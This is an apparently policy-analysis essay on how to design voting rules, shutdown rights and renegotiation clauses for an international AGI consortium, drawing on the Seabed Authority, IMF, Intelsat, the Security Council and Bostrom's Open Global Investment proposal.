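The United States has often accepted far less than half the votes, as in the IMF and the international fusion project. But the IMF does not build anything, and the United States was not far ahead of its partners in fusion. The closest parallel to an AGI consortium is early Intelsat, where the United States insisted on a majority. It accepted the 40 per cent cap only after it had settled the main questions of technology. This record supports Forethought's prediction for a consortium's first few years but weakens it for later ones.

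The Seabed Authority is the most disputed case. Forethought's rough note on voting structures states that the United States refused to join without weighted voting. If so, the case suggests that stricter terms could keep the leading state out of an AGI consortium.

### The International Seabed Authority

The Authority regulates mining on the deep seabed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Reagan objected to the Convention's mining rules, and governments renegotiated them in the early 1990s. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement in 1994. It changed both the substance of the rules and the voting.

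Members no longer had to finance a mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Developing countries that wanted mining technology would have to seek it on commercial terms. Production would follow commercial principles, and the agreement restricted subsidies.

The agreement also gave the Authority a Council of 36 members in five groups.

| Group | Seats | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | Its own |
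| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Its own |
| Major exporters of the minerals, at least two of them developing countries | 4 | Its own |
| Developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | 6 | Developing countries |
| Countries elected for regional balance | 18 | Developing countries, for those that qualify |

The Council seeks consensus first. If it cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. This is slightly looser than the rule in Forethought's summary, which requires a majority in favour in every chamber. In a chamber of four, three members must object to block a decision, so a two-two split does not block it.

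The United States would therefore have no veto on the Council. To block a decision, it would need two of the other three members of the consumers' chamber, or any 12 other members of a full Council. But it would always have a seat if it wanted one, even if another economy overtook it, because the agreement reserves a place among the consumers for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994. An AGI charter that reserved a seat for the country with the most compute on the day of signing would likewise let that country keep its seat after losing its lead.

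Under a separate rule for mining applications, the Council can reject an application recommended by the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two investors in a chamber of four can therefore block a rejection. If the Council does nothing, the application normally succeeds after 60 days. An AGI consortium that copied this rule for releasing models would favour developers whenever governments disagreed, so a cautious charter would need to reject releases by default.

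The United States would have its greatest power in the Finance Committee, which has 15 members. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention* explains that the five largest contributors have guaranteed seats there and that the committee decides substantive matters by consensus. Each member can therefore block the budget. This change helped persuade the Clinton administration to support the Convention.

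The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, and Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention. *Senate Executive Report 108-10* describes the new mining rules as meeting the objections of the United States and other industrialised countries. Bellinger, who had been the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, testified that the 1994 changes satisfactorily addressed all of Reagan's concerns about seabed mining. Negroponte, Bush's deputy secretary of state, made the same case and quoted a letter from George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. Shultz wrote that the Reagan administration had promised to support ratification if its demands on the seabed were met.

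These officials were trying to persuade the Senate, so they had reason to present the terms favourably. Other rich countries seem to have found the terms acceptable too. The US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-9* reports that by October 2007 every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had joined, most of them only after the 1994 changes.

The United States remains outside the Convention because the Senate has never approved it. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting. Opponents raised issues other than voting weights. For example, some said the Convention would let the UN levy taxes, a claim Negroponte tried to rebut.

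The voting rules mattered, since a guaranteed seat and the budget veto helped to win over the White House. But presidents of both parties accepted terms without weighted voting, let alone an American majority, so Forethought's explanation is probably wrong. The Authority is better evidence that the United States can refuse a treaty after winning most of what it asked for. About a third of the Senate could block an AGI treaty even if the treaty gave the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

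The case is a limited guide to AGI. Companies were not yet mining the deep seabed commercially, so an American president gave up little by accepting one seat in 36. The United States could also stay outside the Convention and lose little, because its policy was already to follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans. The leading state in AI would have a similar choice if it could get the chips and researchers it needed without signing anything.

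### Washington's position in 2026

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, explained the vote by calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

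The panel cannot regulate anything, and no country has a weighted vote on it. Lovelace objected to any UN role in technologies that she expected would determine economic and strategic competition, so a different distribution of votes would not have answered her objection.

American officials have attended some international meetings on AI. In July the White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. The United States also signed a statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries at the Pax Silica summit in June. At the G7 summit earlier that month, leaders talked mainly about supply chains, sharing incident reports, infrastructure and child safety, and did not agree to any joint control over AI development.

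Domestic policy also suggests that the leading state is unlikely to join on stricter terms. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The government does not require its own approval for a release, so it would have to change policy sharply to accept a rule requiring approval from five allies.

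Three days later, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In an AGI consortium, foreign governments could impose such limits by vote. This administration would probably resist that more strongly than losing a few percentage points of equity.

None of this shows that 52 per cent is the right figure, and allies could reasonably open with stricter terms and treat 52 per cent as a fallback. The administration's stated objections would apply whether the American share was 52 per cent or 40. If Washington will not share control at all, allies gain nothing by offering it a majority in advance. If a crisis persuaded it to share control, that crisis would also change which terms it was willing to accept.

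The other founders could also ask for safeguards that don't change the American vote share. Forethought doubts that the United States would let every founder switch off the data centres. A milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founder a fixed fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy only its own. Since half the compute would be outside the United States, the eight other founders could together threaten to destroy that half. If they divided it equally, each would control about 6 per cent of the total, too little to deter much alone.

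### Shares in place of a treaty

Bostrom's Open Global Investment is an alternative for people who expect no treaty. Under this model, people and governments around the world would buy shares in AI companies. Bostrom describes this as close to how things work now, since anyone with access to American stock markets can already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta.

Shareholders would influence a company by voting, but some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, three classes of share carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and allocate the most powerful shares to "key parties". If investors around the world held 900 million ordinary shares and the founders held one million of the most powerful class, the founders would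 own about 0.1 per cent of the company but have nearly 53 per cent of the votes. One member's control can therefore be as hard to see in a company's charter as in a consortium's. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, and he would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely.

Foreign governments would have other ways to exert influence:

- They could regulate AI products at home and refuse entry to a company that broke local law.
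- If the company's charter gave it a public mission, they could sue in American courts when it neglected that mission.
- They could put diplomatic or economic pressure on Washington.
- As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory.

Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard in which a group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres. The data centres would shut down if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent, but no single country could.

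*Open Global Investment*, an online summary of the proposal, compares it with the treaty models in a set of ratings. These follow Bostrom's views where he has given them and are otherwise the summary's own.

| | One open AI company | CERN model | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years |
| Large government funding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance by existing AI companies | Medium | Low | Low |
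| Difficulty of protecting secrets | Medium | High | High |
| Discouragement of rival projects | Medium | High | Medium |
| Control | Host government and company leaders | The UN or all governments | Participating governments |

Bostrom's main argument against the treaty models is that property rights may be more reliable than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War to continue full cooperation on atomic energy between their countries after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology. Under American law, a later act of Congress can override even a ratified treaty. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

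If the United States took over the company and paid a fair price, foreign investors would get their money back but lose any say in what the AGI did. Short of a takeover, the government can cap foreign ownership, restrict foreign investors' voting rights and compel companies to put its orders first, as Bostrom describes in his discussion of defence companies. For the plan to work fully, the United States would have to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Critics doubt that it could make such a promise credible. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds in large amounts, so they evidently expect the country to keep its financial commitments.

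He concedes that an Intelsat-style body would have some advantages. Governments might consider it more legitimate than a foreign company, and its profits would not go first to the American tax authorities. China might also be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American company, though he thinks either outcome is remote at present.

### Wealth and the host government

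Open Global Investment gives influence to people who can afford shares, regardless of their judgement or concern for others. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person. He asks critics to compare this with the realistic alternatives, such as an American government project or a privately held company, where those people would probably have even less. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of the poor and decide democratically how to vote them.

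That reply is reasonable if the comparison is with a purely American project, but weaker if it is with a consortium that has a formula for sharing benefits. Kenya would receive 0.07 per cent of the equity for free under Forethought's plan, while here it would have to buy every share.

The researcher Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies, who he thinks have made human extinction more likely. Bostrom is wary of retroactively punishing people for investing under the rules that existed at the time. He would allow higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the rates were not close to confiscatory.

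Bostrom responds to the concern about the host government's power by arguing that the plan provides two ways to stop a dangerous system: the company can decide not to build or release it, and the government can forbid it. In a state-run project, only the government has to agree to proceed. Foreign shareholders with enough votes could make the company refuse, which would give them some power to restrain an American president who wanted its help. But they would have no vote on the government's decision to forbid a system. Even a foreign majority among Anthropic's shareholders could not have voted down Washington's June 2026 order against its models.

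Bostrom suggests that governments could start with a company and add a treaty when that became politically possible. The United States followed that order in the 1960s, with Comsat first and Intelsat two years later.

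## Does a dominant member obey the votes, and does its advantage fade?

A vote restrains the leading state only if that state accepts the result. A charter that gives it a majority of the votes at the start also needs a way to end that majority if its lead disappears or its partners come to regret the agreement. No voting formula solves either problem, but older institutions provide evidence on both.

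### Who runs the IMF

According to the academic network PONARS Eurasia, the political scientist Randall Stone has observed that the United States has 17 per cent of the IMF's votes but "runs the show". In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that formal and informal rules operate side by side. Members ordinarily follow the formal rules, but when the leading state cares intensely about a decision, they let it take control informally, because it has good alternatives to the organisation and might otherwise use them.

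Stone defines power by a state's alternatives to the organisation. A state that can get what it wants elsewhere cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly, so other members tolerate some exceptions to keep it involved. But they take part voluntarily, and each exception makes the organisation look more like a tool of American policy. If the leading state intervenes too often, the organisation loses the legitimacy that made it useful.

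At the IMF, the United States relies on a back channel to management. The Executive Board, which casts the votes, is weak, and members delegate a great deal to the staff and the Managing Director. American officials can therefore influence a loan before the board votes.

Stone worked in the IMF's archives and interviewed staff and executive directors. He also tested his argument against IMF records of which loan conditions borrowers met, which ones the IMF changed or waived, and when it suspended a programme. If he is right, American influence should lead the IMF to make exceptions to its rules when countries that matter to Washington urgently need money. He illustrates his argument with five crises: Mexico in 1994–95, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001.

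Researchers broadly agree that countries important to the United States get larger loans or easier conditions. They disagree about how large the effect is and how much of it comes from informal influence, since the United States is also the largest shareholder and its votes favor the same countries. Some generous loans may also have had good economic reasons. A collapse in Mexico, for example, would have hurt many countries besides the United States.

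Companies may influence the IMF through their own governments. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that IMF loans carried more financial and labour-market conditions when American financial firms lobbied Washington narrowly on banking issues. This is only a correlation, but the company that built an AGI consortium's models would have similar reasons to lobby.

Unwritten custom also determines who gets the top jobs. Since 1945 a European has headed the IMF and the United States has chosen the president of the World Bank. In 2026 IMF members endorsed an open, merit-based process for choosing the Managing Director. ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (2026) says the wording of that endorsement could weaken the custom.

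### Why a strong state might restrain itself

John Ikenberry, another political scientist, is more optimistic about leading states. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied the settlements that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it can expect to keep, and its partners fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can win their cooperation by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power. It gives up some immediate gains in return for an order that others will still support when it is weaker. Ikenberry argues that democracies can make this bargain more credibly than other states, because foreign governments can watch their decisions being made and try to influence them.

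His strongest case is the United States after 1945, and its later acceptance of a 40 per cent cap at Intelsat also fits the argument. But the United States kept vetoes at the IMF and in the UN Security Council, so it bound itself mainly on matters where it could accept losing.

Stone agrees that a leading state harms itself by abusing its position, but doubts that this will deter it when it cares enough about the result. He expects that a declining United States will need to show more restraint to keep institutions legitimate, but he sees striking evidence at the IMF and the World Trade Organization that it has instead exploited its remaining influence.

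Under both arguments, the leading state has a reason for restraint only while it needs its partners. Ikenberry's argument also depends on the state expecting to become weaker. If a state expected AGI to make it much stronger and to replace the foreign researchers and suppliers it depended on, it would have little reason to make the bargain he describes.

### If the host loses a vote

Suppose Forethought's consortium votes on releasing a model and four of the nine founders vote against it, which is enough to block the release under the founders' condition. The model is running in an American data centre, and an American company probably built it, since Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as contractors. If the president ordered the company to give the model to the armed forces anyway, its managers could face penalties under American law for refusing, but might at worst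 lose the contract for disobeying the consortium's board. Anthropic obeyed Washington's order in June 2026 even though it had to cut off its own customers.

The United States could lose a vote only on major decisions, the ones it would care about most. It would also have a good alternative, since it could continue with the chips and staff already in the country. Forethought's voting rules therefore restrain the United States mainly in the situations where Stone expects formal rules to give way.

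The United States might get its way without openly defying a vote. A contractor that worked with American officials every day could discuss designs and test results with them long before the board saw a proposal, as Comsat could at Intelsat. A charter could require the contractor to send every founder the same reports at the same time. It could also forbid the contractor's managers to take instructions from any one government, as CERN's Convention does for its Director-General. But American law could still compel the managers to follow the American government's instructions.

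If the dominant member openly defied a vote, its allies could stop supplying chip-making machines, bring their researchers home and resume their own frontier training. By Ikenberry's reasoning, that should deter a government that expects to need its allies for years. It would deter much less if the disputed model could soon do the researchers' work.

### What physical safeguards add to a vote

Forethought proposes giving every founder shutdown rights and barring anyone from using the model weights without the founders' consent. Both measures are meant to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Forethought would also put half the computing capacity in the United States to make the project attractive to Washington. Keeping the other half abroad would limit how much the United States could seize.

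Placing data centres abroad gives the United States more reason to obey votes. If it ignored one, it would lose half the consortium's computing capacity, which would slow the training of new models. However, the remaining half might be enough to run a finished model, and the US government could requisition chips that American companies owned outside the consortium. The draft treaty would also let a single ally host the whole foreign half. That ally would have far more leverage than the other seven, and the United States would have to win over only one government.

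Shutdown rights would let the allies enforce a vote that the United States had lost. The proposal gives the leaders of all founding members access to the switches, but does not specify whether each could act alone. If so, any founder, even New Zealand, could in effect veto decisions that need only a simple majority, such as a routine purchase. If all nine had to act together, the American leader could prevent a shutdown after a US defection by refusing to take part. A charter could instead require a set share of the founders to agree. The 2026 plan for a worldwide laboratory suggests 30 per cent, which would mean three of the nine.

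Even a well-designed shutdown switch would stop everything a data centre is doing, not just the one decision a vote would have blocked. Allied leaders would hesitate to use it once hospitals and businesses depended on the models. American forces could also guard the data centres on American soil and disconnect the switches there.

The rule on model weights comes closest to enforcing itself, because it works even if the allies do nothing. The allies would have to act to shut down a running model, but a locked model could not start until six founders agreed. Once they unlocked it, however, the country hosting the machines could try to keep a usable copy. That country could also train a replacement if it had the researchers and chips, so a lock might only delay it.

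The draft treaty omits both the switches and the lock, so if the United States defected, its allies would control some of the machines but have no agreed right to stop the rest.

### How the IMF veto survived

The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts the United States' quota, or share of the IMF's capital, at 17.46 per cent in 2022. Once basic votes are counted, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the vote. The other members together have about 83.5 per cent, just short of the 85 per cent needed to change the charter or the quotas.

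In the 1940s the United States had about a third of the votes in the IMF, and amendments to the IMF's charter needed 80 per cent. By the 1970s its share had fallen to about a fifth, close to the point where it would lose its veto. A revision of the charter that took effect in 1978 raised the threshold to 85 per cent. The United States now has roughly half its original share of the votes but can still veto amendments. An AGI charter that reduced the leading state's votes would achieve little if members could raise the threshold at the same time.

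China has 6.40 per cent of the quotas, slightly less than Japan's 6.47, although its economy is more than four times as large. China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa together have 14.82 per cent, just short of a blocking minority.

IMF quota reform has been slow. The IMF's governors approved a package in 2010 that gave emerging economies more influence, but the US Congress took more than five years to approve it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The next review ended in 2020 without a quota increase. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise every member's quota by 50 per cent. This would leave voting shares unchanged, so the United States would keep its veto, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*.

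Even that increase has stalled. IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members holding 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States was not among them. If every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.5 per cent. The Executive Board can postpone the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, and has done so repeatedly. In May 2026 it moved the deadline to 15 November, according to IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

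The American administration says it wants the increase. The president's budget request asked Congress to approve it, and in April 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, told reporters she was optimistic Congress would do so that year, as Lawder and Shalal reported. In June a draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have authorised American consent. In mid-October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure that consent, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). A country's legislature, as well as its executive, can therefore hold a veto, and the legislature can use it by not voting.

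Members have made less progress on changing the voting shares themselves. In April 2026 the IMF's steering committee endorsed principles for future reviews, but the United States had still not ratified the last review (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). In the principles, members acknowledge that they disagree about whether the 2008 quota formula still works, and commit to developing a new one. Bessent wants a new formula too, but the United States could block any that threatened its veto.

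### Permanent seats on the Security Council

The Security Council's most powerful members have kept their privileges even more completely. Forethought notes that the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) insisted on the veto, while smaller countries insisted that a decision also need nine of the 15 votes. The resulting rule is very strict and produces "gridlock by default".

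An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Britain or France could therefore block a proposal to give its seat to India. UN members enlarged the Council in 1965 by adding four elected seats, which left the five vetoes intact.

The Charter also provided for a conference to consider wider changes. If UN members had not held one within ten years, the General Assembly had to put the question on its agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference at an appropriate time, but it never has, so a duty to consider new terms may not lead even to a meeting about them.

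### What was different at Intelsat

| | Intelsat | IMF | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the original advantage | The American share fell from 61 per cent to at most 40 | The American share halved but the veto survived | All five vetoes survived |
| Rival suppliers | European satellites in prospect by 1969, many competitors later | Few for crisis lending | None for resolutions that bind every UN member |
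| Duty to renegotiate | A report by January 1969, then a conference within three months | Regular quota reviews, with no duty to change shares | A review conference on the agenda after ten years |
| Whose consent was necessary | States with two-thirds of the quotas | Members with 85 per cent of the votes or quotas | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members |

The United States could have blocked reform in all three. Intelsat's permanent treaty could take effect only if states holding two-thirds of the quotas accepted it, and the United States held more than half. The consent rules alone therefore cannot explain why it gave way.

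The voting rules did affect how much the United States could control the negotiations. Forethought reports that Intelsat's final conference could amend unresolved parts of the text by a two-thirds majority, so the other delegations could present the United States with a complete treaty to accept or refuse. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block a new distribution of quotas before the governors adopt it, so it never has to publicly reject terms that everyone else supports.

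The 1964 agreement also set some requirements for the permanent terms. They had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let all parties contribute to general policy. These requirements made it harder for the United States to offer a slightly revised version of the interim rules.

The prospect of European satellites, which Lipscy emphasises in his argument about competition, made refusal less attractive to the United States. So did its wish for a single global system, which needed other countries' cooperation. The duty to negotiate by a set date brought the parties together while the United States still had something to gain from agreeing.

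### If the leading state's advantage grows

Forethought's AGI plan copies Intelsat's duty to renegotiate but tries to prevent rivals from emerging. If it succeeded, the resulting monopoly would make the plan safer, but dissatisfied allies would have no rival project to join. That would remove one of the main pressures on the United States to share power.

Waiting favoured the Europeans at Intelsat, but it could help the United States in an AGI consortium. The rising American share of new compute suggests that the American lead in AI may grow, and if it does, the allies will have less to bargain with each year.

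Selling more equity probably wouldn't solve the problem. Once countries had bought all the later shares, the United States would have 52 of 90 voting points. To reduce its share to below a third, and so end its veto over major decisions, the consortium would have to issue more than 66 new points and sell all of them to other countries.

Under those conditions, governments would probably hold the conference, since attending requires little of them, and then leave the voting rules mostly unchanged. The allies could get a better result if the United States still depended on Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology, or if its lead shrank as other countries learned to build similar systems. The United States might also accept limits as insurance if it was unsure which of these would happen. The allies would do best to negotiate those limits before signing, while that uncertainty remains.

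### Wording that makes renegotiation harder to avoid

One way to put force behind the draft treaty's deadline for permanent terms would be to end the whole treaty if members missed it. That would be risky, because the United States might be content to leave with half the data centres and an American contractor. A better clause would keep the consortium running with different votes. For example:

"From 1 January 2036, no member may cast more than 47 per cent of the votes. This limit falls by five percentage points each year until permanent terms take effect."

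The other members would share the excess votes. The United States would lose its majority in 2036. In 2039, a limit of 32 per cent would end its veto over decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. It would therefore have a reason to negotiate early. Using calendar dates also avoids a dispute over whether AGI exists.

The charter would need to require every founder's consent to change or postpone this clause. The same rule should cover the thresholds, so that members cannot repeat what the IMF did in 1978. The IMF's repeated extensions are another reason not to let a simple majority postpone the clause.

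Putting the falling limit in the original treaty would also let it take effect without another American vote, because Congress would have approved it at the start. Each of the IMF's quota increases has had to wait for such a vote. The charter could also follow Intelsat's interim agreement by setting some principles for the permanent terms, such as a rule that no member may hold a majority.

A stronger clause would let each founder leave with a copy of the consortium's models if members missed the deadline. This would restore the competition that helped change Intelsat. It could also give eight more governments dangerous models and restart the race the consortium was supposed to prevent. Allowing founders to resume their own training would be less dangerous, but they would start far behind.

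None of these clauses would help if the United States ignored them. The founders could make that harder by having their consent to use the model weights expire on the same date unless six of them renewed it. If the technical lock still worked, a state that refused new terms would then have to take control of the models as well as break the treaty.

Terms this strict would make the United States less willing to sign. A gradual reduction is easier to accept than a sudden one, because no single year's loss would seem enough reason to leave the consortium. But an American government that expected its lead to keep growing would look ahead to 2039 and might refuse to sign.
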